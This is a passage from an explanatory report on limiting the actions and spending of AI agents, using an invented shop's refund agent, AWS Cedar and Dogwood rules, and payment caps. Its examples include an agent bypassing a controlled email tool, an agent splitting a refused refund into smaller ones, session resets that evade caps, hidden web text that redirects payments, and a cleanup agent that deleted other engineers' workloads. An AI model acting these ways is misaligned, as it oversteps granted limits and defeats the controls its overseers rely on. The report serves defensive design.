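In a December 2025 report, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees brokerage firms in the United States, warned that AI agents might act beyond the user's intended scope and authority. It suggested that firms consider human oversight, records of what agents do, and restrictions on their actions. Diagrid's *The 2026 Compliance Checklist for AI Agents in Banking*, a guide from a software vendor, calls the report the clearest statement on agents by any regulator. The report created no new rules, but a broker's existing duty to supervise its business applies whatever technology it uses.

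None of these texts would require the invented shop to name an owner for its refund agent or cap the agent's refunds. The shop's legal reason for doing both is that it will probably have to pay for the agent's mistakes.

### When a customer's own agent overspends

The positions reverse when the agent belongs to the customer. Suppose Ortiz gives a personal agent her bank login and tells it to spend up to $200 on a coat, and it spends $900. She wants the bank to return the extra $700.

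American banks began restricting such agents in October 2026, weeks after Meta launched a personal assistant called Muse. The National Law Review's *Major Banks Move to Block or Limit Customer-Directed AI Agents* reports that JPMorgan Chase, Citi and Charles Schwab refused to let outside agents log in with customers' credentials. Wells Fargo allows it at the customer's risk, under terms that treat every transaction the agent initiates as authorized. The banks' systems cannot distinguish an agent using a customer's password from the customer, which is the same problem Malhotra had with his token.

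The banks also had commercial reasons to restrict agents' access. The Paypers' *Citi and BofA restrict AI agent access to accounts* describes an estimate that JPMorgan, Bank of America and Wells Fargo would pay $47 billion more a year if their non-interest-bearing deposits had to earn 3 percent. Agents could create that pressure by moving customers' idle money to better accounts. In late October, Gulf News' *Major US banks block AI agents from accessing customer accounts* said there were no confirmed reports of customers losing money through the activity that had alarmed the banks.

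In November, banks warned customers that they could bear the losses when an AI tool makes a mistake or is misused. Infobae's *JPMorgan, Bank of America y Citibank advierten que los clientes serán responsables* (2026) describes an email in which Ally warned that customers are responsible for whatever an AI service does for them, including when it misunderstands an instruction. Chase wrote that customers might be unable to reverse authorized transactions if someone misused their information. Citi's new terms went further, making customers responsible even if the tool leaks their credentials or an attacker hacks it. According to TechRadar's *Major US banks crack down on AI agent use by customers*, customers face no extra liability when they use Citi's own AI tools.

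More's *JPMorgan, Citi, Bank of America warn customers they could be liable* quotes JPMorgan's chief executive, Jamie Dimon, as summing up the banks' position in October by saying "There's a liability transfer." But Black Enterprise's *Major Banks Warn Customers Could Be Liable For AI Mistakes* (2026) points out that a bank's warning does not automatically override federal consumer law.

The Electronic Fund Transfer Act and the rule that implements it, Regulation E, protect consumers against unauthorized transfers. The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's *Electronic Fund Transfers FAQs* explains that a transfer is unauthorized if someone other than the consumer initiates it without actual authority and the consumer gets no benefit from it. The definition normally excludes transfers by a person to whom the consumer gave the card, code or login. The official commentary, quoted in SHAZAM's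 *Reg E and Unauthorized EFT Claims*, applies the exclusion even if that person goes beyond what the consumer allowed. For example, a customer who lends a card to a relative for groceries is fully liable if the relative buys a television.

An AI agent doesn't fit this rule well, because a "person" in the CFPB's *§ 1005.2 Definitions* is a human being or an organisation, and an agent is neither. A court could treat the agent as Ortiz's tool, in which case she made the payment herself. Or it could treat the company running the agent as the person to whom she gave her login. Either way, she probably bears the loss when the agent overspends, so the bank notices mostly restate the existing rule here.

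The rule for theft is different. Under the CFPB's guidance, a transfer is unauthorized if a consumer shares account details with a third party, such as a merchant or lender, and a criminal hacks that party's computers and uses the details to move money. The consumer's carelessness cannot increase her liability, and no agreement can waive her rights under the Act. Citi's term on hacked tools therefore appears unenforceable where the Act protects the customer.

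*Consumer Liability for Unauthorized Transactions Under the Electronic Fund Transfer Act* (Benton, 2025) sets out how much a consumer can lose if a thief takes the means of access to her account. She loses at most $50 if she tells the bank within two business days of learning of the theft, and up to $500 if she takes longer. If she still hasn't told the bank 60 days after it sent the statement showing the first unauthorized transfer, she can lose everything taken between that deadline and her report.

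| What happened to the $900 | Who probably bears the loss |
|---|---|
| The agent misread her $200 limit | Ortiz |
| The agent paid after Ortiz told the bank it was no longer authorized | The bank |
| A criminal stole her login from the agent's provider and sent the money | The bank, except for up to $50 if Ortiz reports it in time |
| Hidden text on a website made the agent send the money to a stranger | Unsettled |

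The last case is hard because nobody stole the login. The bank could argue that Ortiz's agent exceeded its authority, which would make her liable. She could reply that the stranger got access to her account through fraud. The CFPB's 2021 answers on unauthorized transfers contain no such example. The National Law Review reports that regulators have told banks the law on authorization and liability may need clarifying.

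Ortiz can improve her position by telling the bank directly when she stops using an agent, because deleting the app gives the bank no notice. The National Law Review advises banks to record the agent's name and provider when a customer gives such notice, and to be ready to replace her credentials. If she used a credit card, a different statute would limit her liability to $50, but only for use by someone without "actual, implied, or apparent authority". Ortiz might have to argue that the coat seller had no good reason to believe her agent was authorized to spend $900.

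## Limiting which actions an agent may take

Ortiz's $200 limit failed because it was only an instruction to her agent, and no software outside the agent enforced it. Such software can cap actions broadly, by limiting which tools the agent has, or more finely, by restricting the inputs to each tool or allowing a tool call only after certain other steps.

### Tools and inputs

The simplest action cap is to withhold the tool an action requires. The shop's refund agent has no tool for changing a delivery address, so it can't make the change even if a customer talks it into agreeing.

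An employee's permissions are a natural upper limit for an agent working on their behalf. Observer's *Amazon Security Chief Stephen Schmidt on What Customers Really Want From A.I* (2026) reports that AWS chief executive Garman wrote in November that such an agent should inherit at most those permissions, and that many jobs will call for fewer. For example, Joe Kerr, the returns team lead, can edit customer records, but the refund agent doesn't need that permission when he asks it to clear some old claims.

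An agent with a tool that runs code can get around the whole list. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy, 2026) describes an agent that writes its own function for sending email and so bypasses the email tool its company controls. If the shop let its agent run scripts to add up order totals, a script might try to contact the payment system directly, and only the agent's lack of credentials would stop it.

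The shop can also restrict what its tools can do. If the refund tool takes an order number, an amount and a bank account, an attacker could try to persuade the agent to send the money to a different account. The agent cannot redirect the money if the shop removes the account input and has the tool refund only the card that paid for the order.

Even a simple input needs a careful definition. The example refund tool in AWS's *Getting started with Policy in AgentCore* requires one input, a whole number of dollars, so the agent can't use it to refund $74.99. A shop might count in cents instead, but its gateway rule has to use cents too. If Lind sets the cap to 10,000, meaning cents, but the tool treats the amount as dollars, the agent can refund up to $10,000.

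A rule can also fail when the model supplies the data it checks. AWS points out that tool inputs come from the model, whereas a customer's tier can come from a sign-in token, which the model cannot alter. AWS's example rule against refunds on orders more than 90 days old takes the order date from the tool call. If the model enters last week's date for a year-old order, the rule doesn't block the refund. It would be safer for the payment tool to fetch the date from the order system.

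### Amazon's refund rule

AWS made its gateway rules generally available in March 2026. Its guide *Understanding Cedar policies* includes a refund rule written in Cedar. With the long system names shortened, it looks like this:

```
permit (
  principal,
  action == "process_refund",
  resource == "refund-gateway"
)
when { username == "John" && amount < 500 };
```

The principal is whoever makes the request, here a signed-in user. The action is the tool, and the resource is the gateway that handles the call. The condition after "when" requires the user to be John and the amount to be under 500. The shop would put its agent's name in place of John's.

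| Request | Does the rule permit it? | Gateway's response |
|---|---|---|
| John, $499 | Yes | Allow |
| John, $500 | No, because 500 is not less than 500 | Refuse |
| John, $750 | No | Refuse |
| Another user, $50 | No | Refuse |

The gateway refuses a $750 refund, even though the rule doesn't prohibit it, because Cedar refuses every request that no rule permits. According to Cedar's documentation, this makes rules easier to understand, since people only have to consider what each one allows. This default also protects the shop when Lind connects a new tool, because the agent can't use the tool until someone writes a rule permitting it.

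Cedar also has prohibitions, which begin with "forbid" and override any number of permissions.

Suppose the shop prohibits refunds on orders more than 90 days old. John's $499 refund on a 120-day-old order now matches both a permission and a prohibition. The gateway refuses it because prohibitions override permissions, regardless of the order of the rules. Brandt can therefore rely on the 90-day rule without checking every permission her colleagues have written or will write later. If permissions could override prohibitions, someone who wrote a generous holiday rule might accidentally allow refunds on old orders.

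An exception to a prohibition does not grant permission. If the shop exempts goods under warranty from the 90-day rule, a $900 warranty refund no longer matches the prohibition, but the gateway still blocks it because no rule permits a refund that large. A prohibition with no conditions is useful in an emergency, as in an AWS example that turns off the refund tool while leaving the other tools working.

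One weak point in this design is that Cedar skips any rule that produces an error, such as a rule that uses information missing from the request. Skipping a permission can at worst cause an unnecessary refusal, but skipping a prohibition may let through a call that should have been refused. Cedar's designers considered refusing every request when a rule produces an error, but one faulty rule could then stop an application that had worked well with a hundred others. AWS reduces the risk by checking rules against the tools' definitions before the rules take effect.

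### When a rule differs from its intent

AWS introduces its refund rule by saying that refunds must be "limited to $500 or less", but the code permits only amounts less than $500, so a refund of exactly $500 would be blocked. After the code, AWS describes the limit in the same guide as less than $500. It uses that wording again in its instructions for writing rules in plain English, where it also warns that precision is essential.

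The difference affects only refunds of exactly $500, but shops often use round prices. If a popular coat costs $500, every full refund for it goes to a person, and the staff may not realise why. Replacing "<" with "<=" fixes this. The invented shop's policy allows refunds up to and including $100, so Lind has to write "amount <= 100".

The condition also allows negative amounts, because minus $200 is less than $500. A negative refund might fail or charge the customer, depending on the payment tool. The shop can block negative refunds by also requiring the amount to be greater than zero.

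AWS's automatic analysis finds some mistakes in rules. In one of AWS's examples, someone wrote "and" instead of "or", so the rule permits a refund only if the customer's tier is both Gold and Platinum, which is impossible. Another rule permits bulk discounts on orders of at least 100 items or fewer than 100 items, which covers every order.

The analysis can also compare an old rule with a new one. In AWS's example, a shop blocks bulk discounts on limited-edition products, then changes the rule to block them only when the order also exceeds 200 items. The new rule is more permissive, although the extra condition makes it look stricter, because an order for 73 limited-edition items now gets the discount.

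These checks can't determine whether the shop meant "$500 or less" or "less than $500", because both rules are consistent. A person has to test the boundary. AWS's tutorial tests a $1,000 limit with refunds of $500 and $2,000, which would give the same results whether or not the limit included $1,000. Brandt should ask Lind to try $99, $100 and $101, along with zero and a negative amount.

### What one call leaves out

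According to AWS's *Schema constraints*, a Cedar rule at the gateway can use the caller's identity, the tool and the tool's inputs. The 90-day example also uses the current time. The rule cannot check from this information whether the agent looked up the order before refunding it, whether the customer proved who they were, or whether the shop has already refunded the same jacket.

Suppose the customer with the torn jacket receives $75, opens a new chat an hour later and tells the same story. The gateway allows another $75 because the call is identical to the first one. The agent might notice the earlier refund if it appears in the order record, but the shop would again be depending on the model to catch it.

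Many useful limits concern a sequence of calls. InfoQ (2026) gives the examples of requiring approval before an action and barring contact with outsiders after the agent handles confidential data. In August, InfoQ reported on Dogwood, an AWS language that adds such rules to Cedar. The gateway records each call in a session, and a Dogwood rule can require that an earlier call took place within a set time.

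AWS's *Authoring temporal policies* describes a bank-transfer rule that lets an agent send money to an account only if it looked up that account within the past hour. If the agent skips the lookup, or looks up one account and then tries to pay another, the gateway blocks the transfer. The shop could use the same pattern to require that its agent look up an order before refunding it. If the agent looked up order 12346 but then entered 12364, the rule would block the refund.

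In other examples, an approval is valid for only one transfer, or the agent must wait one minute between transfers. The gateway records a tool's result shortly after the call finishes, so if an agent makes its next call too quickly, the gateway may wrongly refuse it because the earlier step hasn't been recorded yet.

The main limitation is that the history covers only one session, and no rule can look back more than 24 hours. AWS's *Temporal policies* also explains that the caller supplies the session ID. A caller can therefore erase the history by starting a new session, much as Malhotra's "Sachin" agent got a new allowance by changing its name.

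The effect of starting a new session depends on the rule. If a rule requires an earlier lookup, the agent has to repeat it, which does no harm. But if a rule forbids a fourth refund, a new session resets the count to zero. AWS warns that such a count is not a security control against a determined caller. The shop should have its own software assign the session numbers, and it still needs another way to catch a customer who returns in a new chat.

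### Rules on paths

Kaptein and colleagues propose a more general kind of rule, which applies to the whole sequence of steps an agent takes, or its path. They argue that many violations are visible only in the path. Reading a customer database and sending an email are both normal, for example, but an agent that reads the database and then emails someone outside the company may be leaking data.

Each of their rules is a function of four inputs:

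π(A, P, s\*, Σ) → a number from 0 to 1

A is the agent's identity, including its registered purpose and owner. P is the path so far, s\* is the action the agent proposes, and Σ is the state of the organisation, meaning facts that no single agent's history contains. The result is the probability that the proposed action would break the rule. The same inputs must always give the same result, so that an auditor can reproduce the decision.

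A list of permitted tools is a special case of the framework that uses only the agent's identity and the type of action. AWS's Cedar rule also uses the action's inputs, and a Dogwood rule adds part of the path. Instructions in a prompt don't fit the framework because they make some paths less likely without checking any.

The organisation's state matters when several agents interact. In an example from the paper, a bank keeps its advisers and traders apart so that traders can't profit from knowing about confidential deals. An advisory agent that has read about a pending deal gives a task to a trading agent. Both agents stay within their own permissions, but together they may pass confidential information from the advisers to the traders. A rule can prevent this only if a shared record shows what each agent has read.

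For the shop, a path rule might permit a refund only if all of these conditions hold:

| Input | Condition |
|---|---|
| Agent's identity | The registry lists refund-agent-01 as active, with a current named owner |
| Steps so far | The customer entered a code sent to the email address on the order, and the agent then looked up that order |
| Proposed action | The refund is for the same order, and is more than $0 but no more than $100 |
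| State of the organisation | The order has no fraud hold, and all refunds on it, including this one, add up to no more than its price |

The rule returns 0 if every condition holds and 1 otherwise. The first $75 refund for the torn jacket passes. When the customer comes back in a new chat for a second $75 refund, the last condition fails because the refunds would total $150, which is more than the jacket's price. It would also fail if a clerk had made the first refund by phone.

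Comparing the total refunded on an order with its price allows a customer to return a shirt on Monday and a belt on Thursday. A simpler rule that forbids more than one refund per order would block the second refund.

The shared record has to be up to date. If the customer makes the same claim in two chats at once, the gateway might check both claims before recording either refund, and pay twice. The paper's system can miss violations like this when many agents act at the same time. The shop could prevent the double refund by having the payment tool lock an order until it has recorded the first refund.

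Sharing the record is harder if a company's agents run on different platforms. Madelein van der Hout, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, told Observer that large companies will need to govern such agents as one environment, and that the industry has not fully worked out how. If the shop's phone agent runs on another company's platform, Lind has to make sure that agent's refunds are also added to the record.

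The shop also has to decide what happens when the gateway breaks down. Kaptein and colleagues recommend blocking all actions wherever regulations require guaranteed control. If the shop blocked all refunds during an hour's outage, about 100 would be delayed, which is probably better than issuing refunds without limits for an hour.

Some of the paper's rules give a graded score. For example, a rule about sending data outside the company might return a higher number if the agent has read more sensitive files. The framework then combines the scores from all the rules:

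v = 1 − (1 − π₁)(1 − π₂)…(1 − πₙ)

Ten rules that each return 0.1 produce a combined score of about 0.65, so the system might block an action even though no single rule gives it a high score. The authors acknowledge this problem. The formula also assumes that the rules are independent, so it counts the same risk repeatedly when several rules react to the same sensitive file.

A graded score is a probability only if about 70 percent of actions that score 0.7 turn out to be violations, and likewise for other scores. Nobody has enough labelled records to confirm this, and the paper's example system treats the scores as severity ratings. The shop's rule avoids this problem because each of its conditions is either true or false.

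The paper offers a framework and reports no experiments. Kaptein and Khan are affiliated with Kyvvu, which develops the example system, so they have a commercial interest in the approach. The authors assume that agents don't plan around the rules, but they call this assumption fragile because an agent with long-term memory and access to its own scores might learn to take steps that each look harmless but together achieve something forbidden.

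### The deletion incident

An agent without an action cap can do a lot of damage quickly. Malhotra, whose team runs the systems that test and merge code at Anthropic, had a cleanup agent that took 90 seconds to delete about 200 workloads belonging to some 20 engineers. The agent had listed workloads it judged no longer useful, but one stage of its command produced no output, so the command ran without the filter that was supposed to select them.

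Some of the deleted workloads were long training runs, and Malhotra says some of these may not have saved their progress. The talk gives no figure for how much work could not be recovered.

A neighbouring team built a check that Kubernetes runs before it carries out a deletion. The check allows a fixed number of deletions per hour for each kind of resource in each namespace, a section of the system reserved for a particular team or purpose. Malhotra argues against the more obvious response, taking away the agent's permission to delete things, because the agent will eventually have something legitimate to delete, and a person will then have to press Enter for it.

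People can bypass the cap in exceptional cases, but not from inside an agent's session, where the agent can only ask a person to run the command. Malhotra estimates that a rate limit would have stopped the original deletion after a few tens of workloads.

That estimate depends on how the workloads were distributed, since each namespace has its own allowance. If each of the 20 engineers had ten workloads in a separate namespace, a cap of ten deletions per namespace would have let the agent delete all 200. To limit the total damage, a company also needs a cap across all namespaces.

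Other action caps might have prevented the deletion. If the delete tool had required a filter as an input, the gateway could have refused a call without one. This wouldn't have helped if the agent's command had turned the selection into 200 separate calls, each naming one workload. A rule that the agent may delete only workloads it created would have covered both cases and protected the other engineers. But it would stop the agent from cleaning up anything a person had left behind.

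### Two tests for granting an action

Malhotra uses two criteria to decide what an agent may do without a person. One is whether a mistake would be visible. His team's agent may switch software tests back on, because if it does so wrongly, the test fails and a red warning appears on a dashboard. It may not switch tests off, because if it did so wrongly, every check could stay green while a bug moved toward release.

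The other test is whether the agent could restore the previous state after a mistake and whether the potential damage is acceptable. If both are true, the agent may go ahead, and the system logs the action. Otherwise someone else has to approve it. For example, an agent may turn on a new feature for Anthropic's own staff, because it can turn the feature off again if they report bugs. It can't release the feature to customers without a separate key.

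An action may pass one test and fail the other. People noticed the deletion of 200 workloads, but nobody could undelete a running job.

Suppose Brandt is considering two new tools for the refund agent, one that gives store credit and one that changes delivery addresses. The tests give these results:

| Mistake | Does it show itself? | Can the agent undo it? |
|---|---|---|
| Refund too large | Rarely, because an overpaid customer has little reason to complain | No, the shop has to ask for the money back |
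| Refund wrongly refused | Yes, the customer complains | Yes, by paying |
| Store credit too large | Rarely | Only until the customer spends it |
| Wrong delivery address | Only when the parcel fails to arrive | Only until the parcel leaves the warehouse |

If the shop applied Malhotra's tests strictly, a person would have to approve every refund, because an overpayment is hard to notice and hard to reverse. The shop lets the agent issue refunds anyway because the $100 cap keeps each mistake small. This is reasonable for one refund, but small losses can accumulate unnoticed, so the shop also needs a limit on total refunds.

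The shop can also change the actions so that they do better on the tests. If it waits a day before sending each refund, Brandt can cancel a bad one. Customers won't like the delay, so the shop might apply it only to refunds over $50. A daily list of the largest refunds and the customers with the most claims would make her more likely to notice a problem.

Store credit is somewhat safer than a refund, since the shop can cancel credit that the customer hasn't spent. Brandt could reasonably set a higher limit for it. The advantage disappears if customers usually spend their credit within minutes.

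A thief who gets into a customer's account could change the delivery address to redirect a $900 parcel. A cap on amounts wouldn't prevent this, because an address change involves no payment. The rule for address changes should depend on the value of the order. The agent might change the address on any order under $100 that hasn't left the warehouse, and pass other requests to a person. The shop should also notify the customer at the email address it already had, so that the real customer can object in time.

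### The cost of blocking legitimate work

Every cap in this section can also stop the agent from doing its job. Kaptein and colleagues account for this in their framework by maximizing the agents' useful work while keeping expected violations below a set level. If they only minimized violations, the best system would be one that blocked everything.

Brandt faces this trade-off if she considers lowering the refund limit from $100 to $60. Suppose 25 of the agent's 100 refunds an hour fall between those amounts. If a clerk needs four minutes to check each one, the checks take 100 minutes of staff time, which costs about $33 at $20 an hour. Suppose also that the wrong refunds in this group average $80 and the clerk would catch them all. If 1 percent are wrong, the lower limit would save $20 an hour, so the shop would lose money on the change and 25 customers an hour would wait longer. If 3 percent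 are wrong, it would save $60 an hour, more than the staff time costs.

The shop can estimate how many deserved refunds a rule would block before enforcing it. Kaptein and colleagues recommend first running a new rule in a mode that records what it would have blocked without blocking anything, and AWS's gateway has such a mode. Brandt can then review a week of these records and count the customers who deserved their refunds.

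This kind of trial can't show how the agent will behave once refusals are enforced. Kaptein and colleagues warn that restrictions can lead agents to act in ways nobody anticipated. If the gateway refuses a $150 refund, the agent might pass the case to a person or try two $75 refunds. Researchers have measured how often enforced rules block legitimate requests in simulated customer service, and their results appear later in this report.

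A refusal can do less damage if it includes the reason. If the gateway returns only "denied", the agent may retry the same call or tell the customer that no refund is possible. If it returns "the customer has not confirmed the code sent by email", the agent can ask for the code and continue. Kaptein and colleagues distinguish blocking an action, which ends the task, from steering, which pauses the task for a hint or a person's approval. The shop should steer when a step is missing and block when an order has a fraud hold.

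Rules also go out of date. Malhotra points out that a list of permitted actions is a prediction of what the agent will need, and a team often makes it before seeing the agent do much real work. For low-stakes actions, he prefers to let the agent act within a rate limit and monitor its overall activity. The shop might treat order lookups this way, since one unnecessary lookup does little harm. It would still need to limit the number of lookups, because an agent that looked up every order would expose a great deal of customer data.

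## Limiting how much an agent may spend

Refunds that each pass every rule on actions can still add up to more than the shop can afford, so the shop also needs caps on two kinds of spending. The refund agent pays customers about $96,000 on a normal day, and the shop pays to run the agent, mostly in charges for using the model. If handling a refund costs 5 cents, that adds $120 a day.

A fault can raise an agent's payouts without raising its running costs, or the reverse. An agent that approves every claim immediately pays out a great deal but costs little to run. An agent that looks up the same order all night pays out nothing but runs up model charges.

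### Caps on payouts

The agent's registry entry allows 120 refunds an hour, which would come to $12,000 at $100 each. Brandt would rather limit the total refunded, so she replaces the count with caps of $6,000 an hour and $110,000 a day. She keeps the $100 limit on each refund and adds a cap of $200 per customer in any 30 days.

| Cap | Failure it catches | What still gets through |
|---|---|---|
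| $100 per refund | A misplaced digit, such as $750 for a $75 jacket | Any number of smaller refunds |
| $200 per customer in 30 days | One customer who makes claim after claim | A fraudster with many accounts |
| $6,000 an hour | A sudden fault that approves everything | A slower fault that stays under $6,000 each hour |
| $110,000 a day | A slower fault that lasts all day | Bad refunds that fit within a normal day's total |

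The hourly cap is 50 percent above normal spending, while the daily cap is only about 15 percent above it, because busy and quiet hours partly cancel out over a day. The daily cap still would not stop a fault that added $10,000 of bad refunds to an ordinary day. A cap of $100,000 would stop it, but honest customers would then have to wait whenever returns ran slightly above normal.

Some businesses could also limit the hours when an agent can spend money. AWS's *Authoring Dogwood policies from natural language in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* includes a rule that permits refunds of up to $2,500 only between 9 a.m. and 5 p.m. UTC. The time limit protects a company whose staff go home at night. It wouldn't suit the invented shop, which would have to fit a day's refunds into eight hours, at $12,000 an hour.

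### How much a fault can cost

Exposure is the most the shop can lose before it stops a faulty agent. Suppose a bad software update at midnight makes the agent approve 1,000 $100 refunds an hour. Each refund goes to a different customer, so the per-customer cap doesn't stop them.

| Caps in force | Most the agent can pay out in 24 hours from midnight |
|---|---|
| $100 per refund | 1,000 × $100 × 24 = $2.4 million |
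| $100 per refund and $6,000 an hour | $6,000 × 24 = $144,000 |
| $100 per refund, $6,000 an hour and $110,000 a day | $110,000 |

With all three caps in place, the agent reaches the $6,000 hourly cap in under four minutes each hour and the daily cap just after 6 p.m. The daily total resets at midnight, and the losses resume. The caps give the shop time to notice the fault, but a person or an automatic control still has to stop the agent.

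The loss also depends on when the fault begins. If it begins at noon, the agent has already issued about $48,000 of ordinary refunds, which leaves $62,000 under that day's cap. It can then pay out another $72,000 between midnight and the following noon. The 24-hour loss is $134,000, although the agent never exceeds $110,000 on either date.

If an alarm stops the agent after five minutes, the loss falls to about $8,300, because at 1,000 refunds an hour the agent can issue only about 83 in that time. An hourly cap may reduce this further, depending on how the shop measures an hour.

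The simplest method is a fixed window, in which the total resets to zero every hour on the hour. Suppose the fault starts just after 9:56 on a night when the agent has paid out almost nothing since 9:00. The agent pays out $6,000 by 10:00, the total resets, and it pays out another $6,000 before 10:04. The shop has lost $12,000 in about seven minutes under a cap of $6,000 an hour.

A refilling allowance avoids the sudden reset. Engineers call it a token bucket. The shop's allowance holds at most $6,000, and each refund takes its amount out. Software adds $100 a minute, or $6,000 an hour, until the allowance is full again. The faulty agent empties it in just under four minutes and can then issue only one $100 refund a minute. After *t* hours, the most it can have paid out is

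the smaller of $100,000 × *t* and $6,000 + $6,000 × *t*

The first amount is the total of the payments attempted because of the fault, and the second is the total the allowance permits. At five minutes these are about $8,300 and $6,500, so the shop loses at most about $6,500.

This allowance still permits nearly $12,000 in an hour, because the agent can spend the full $6,000 and then the refill. To keep every 60-minute period within $6,000, the shop could either hold less in the allowance or use a rolling window, which adds up the refunds from the previous 60 minutes each time the agent requests another.

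| Method | Most lost in 5 minutes | In 7.2 minutes | In 60 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| No hourly cap | $8,300 | $12,000 | $100,000 |
| Fixed window, $6,000 | $8,300 | $12,000 | $12,000 |
| Allowance holding $6,000, refilling at $6,000 an hour | $6,500 | $6,700 | $12,000 |
| Allowance holding $1,000, refilling at $5,000 an hour | $1,400 | $1,600 | $6,000 |
| Rolling window, $6,000 | $6,000 | $6,000 | $6,000 |

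Of these limits, the $1,000 allowance protects best against a short fault. It also covers the shop's normal $4,000 an hour in refunds, but 25 average refunds at once would use it up, so honest customers would have to wait if a courier lost a van full of parcels. A rolling window handles such a rush better, but once the agent has spent the $6,000, customers may get no refunds for most of an hour. Brandt should check how unevenly refunds arrived over the past year before choosing.

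### Reserving money before paying it

Any of these caps can fail if the gateway handles two refunds at once. Suppose the agent has paid out $5,900 this hour and two customers each request $100.

| Step | Refund A | Refund B | Actual total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gateway reads $5,900 | | $5,900 |
| 2 | | Gateway reads $5,900 | $5,900 |
| 3 | $5,900 + $100 is within the cap, so it pays | | $6,000 |
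| 4 | | $5,900 + $100 is within the cap, so it pays | $6,100 |

Here the shop overspends by only $100, but the excess grows with the number of simultaneous requests. If 50 arrived together, the shop could exceed the cap by $4,900. AWS's *Technical deep dive* (2026) describes an agent that books a flight, a hotel and a rental car in parallel from one budget. AWS expects such collisions at scale and prevents them by setting the money aside before paying.

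For the shop, the procedure could work like this:

1. The gateway gives the refund a permanent number, based on the order and the return. If it already has a result under that number, it sends back that result and pays nothing.
2. The gateway adds the new amount to everything already paid or reserved. If the sum is within every cap, it reserves the amount. Otherwise it refuses the refund. No other request can read or change the totals during this step.
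3. The gateway tells the payment tool to send the money.
4. If the payment succeeds, the gateway confirms it by moving the amount from "reserved" to "paid".
5. If the payment fails, the gateway releases the reservation, and the money becomes available for other refunds.

In the example, refund A's reservation brings the total to $6,000. When the gateway checks refund B, it gets $6,100 and refuses.

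A payment can also end without a clear result, such as when the connection drops. The gateway should then keep the money reserved until it has checked the payment tool's records. If it released the money and the payment had succeeded, the running total would be too low and the agent could exceed the cap.

A company can make the same mistake when writing a rule. InfoQ's *AWS Open-Sources Dogwood, Extending Cedar to Govern Sequences of Agent Tool Calls* (2026) describes three $2,000 transfers that arrive together under a $5,000 cap. A rule that adds up completed transfers allows all three, because none has completed yet. Changing one word so that the rule adds up requested transfers blocks the third. However, a requested transfer that later fails may still use up part of the cap. The company can avoid this by reserving the amount when the agent requests a transfer and releasing it if the transfer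 fails.

### Double payments and split refunds

A retry can make the shop pay twice without exceeding any cap. Suppose the agent refunds $20 for a missing button on a $75 jacket. The payment tool sends the money, but the connection fails before the confirmation arrives. The agent's software treats the payment as failed and sends it again. The customer gets $40, which is less than both the $100 limit and the jacket's price.

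The permanent number in step 1 prevents this, as long as the payment tool also recognises it. Programmers call such a number an idempotency key, because repeating a request with the same key has no further effect. In AWS's *Process a payment*, each payment request carries one, called a "client token". The sample code generates a random token as it makes the call, so software that repeats the whole step would create a new token, and the payment service could not match the retry to the original request. The developer needs to save the first token and reuse it.

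The model can also cause a double payment if it repeats a tool call after an unclear response. AWS's *Enable safe agentic payments with built-in guardrails using Amazon Bedrock AgentCore payments* gives this as one reason to enforce spending limits outside the model. The shop's gateway should create the refund number, because the model might generate a new one when it retries.

Splitting is a different problem because the agent makes several payments on purpose. After the gateway refuses Maria Ortiz's $300 refund, the agent could issue three $100 refunds. Each is within the limit, and together they equal the price of her coat, so the earlier rule comparing refunds with the order's price doesn't catch them either. AWS's *Control agent behaviors and cost beyond a single action* describes the same pattern in purchasing, where an agent places a series of orders, each small enough to avoid approval.

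Brandt's $200 customer cap would stop the third payment, but Ortiz would already have $200 that no person had approved. Applying the $100 limit to the agent's total refunds on the order would be better. The first $100 would go through, and the second would need a supervisor's approval. Honest customers who return several items from one order would also have to wait once their refunds passed $100.

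The agent may split a refund without intending to evade the limit. After the gateway refuses $300 as too much, trying smaller amounts is an obvious next way to satisfy the customer. The gateway should therefore state in its refusal that the limit covers the whole order.

### Where payment products enforce the cap

A company that buys a payment product for its agents can usually cap spending in one or more of four places.

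| Place | What stops the payment | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Prefunded balance | The account is empty | Automatic top-ups raise the possible loss |
| Card limit | The card issuer declines the charge | It covers only that card |
| Payment policy | The payment service refuses to authorise it | Somebody may write the rule wrongly or loosen it |
| Session limit | The session has used its budget or expired | A new session gets a new budget |

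A prefunded balance is the simplest spending limit. Fireblocks, a company that holds and transfers digital currency for businesses, advises customers to give each agent its own account and keep only a small working budget there. If an attacker takes over the agent, the balance limits the loss even if every other rule fails. But an account that holds $500 and gets a $500 top-up each day could lose $3,500 in a week.

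Fireblocks also warns that its agent software has no built-in spending limit. The software can check that the account holds enough money for a purchase, but a funded account will pay whatever price the seller quotes unless a payment policy forbids it. Mistakes are expensive because nobody can reverse the transfers. Customers set the payment policy in Fireblocks' systems, with a maximum for each payment and for each hour or day. They can also list approved recipients and require two people to approve any change to the rules.

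Fireblocks compares agents that each have their own limits and records to corporate cards. A prepaid card holding $200 would have enforced the limit Ortiz gave her shopping agent. Cards also work at most shops, and their holders can often dispute a charge. But they are a poor fit for agents that buy data or web pages for a few cents at a time, because the fixed fee per card transaction is typically $0.30, according to AWS.

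AWS designed its AgentCore payments service for these small purchases and limits spending by session, a period in which an agent may spend from a particular budget. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore payments* explains that the service denies further payments once the session reaches its budget or expires. The example in AWS's *Create a payment session* allows $100 over 60 minutes. AWS also describes a research agent with a $10 session that buys financial data for $0.50, a supply chain report for $1.20 and a benchmark dataset for $0.80, leaving $7.50 unspent.

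The budget is optional, so a session created without one has a time limit but no spending limit. A session lasts between 15 minutes and 8 hours, according to AWS's *create_payment_session*. An agent that could open its own sessions could keep giving itself new budgets. AWS's recommended setup prevents this by using separate system roles to create sessions and make payments, so no single role can both raise a budget and spend it.

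An agent can stay under its cap in every session and still overspend in total. AWS's gateway can also keep a running total for each session. AWS's *Securing AI agents with temporal policies in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* (2026) gives the example of a bank's trading agent with a $60,000 session cap. The gateway allows trades of $15,000 and $22,000 but blocks one for $30,000 because it would bring the total to $67,000. AWS recommends keeping each session as narrow as possible. If the shop treated every customer conversation as a session with a $100 cap, 1,000 faulty conversations could cost $100,000. The hourly and daily caps therefore need to count spending across all sessions.

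The shop should probably combine a payment policy with a prefunded balance. The gateway would enforce Brandt's caps, and the payment tool would draw on a separate account that holds one day's refund money. If Lind mistyped the daily cap as $1.1 million, the account would still run out at $110,000. This works only if whoever tops up the account asks why it is empty before adding more.

### What it costs to run an agent

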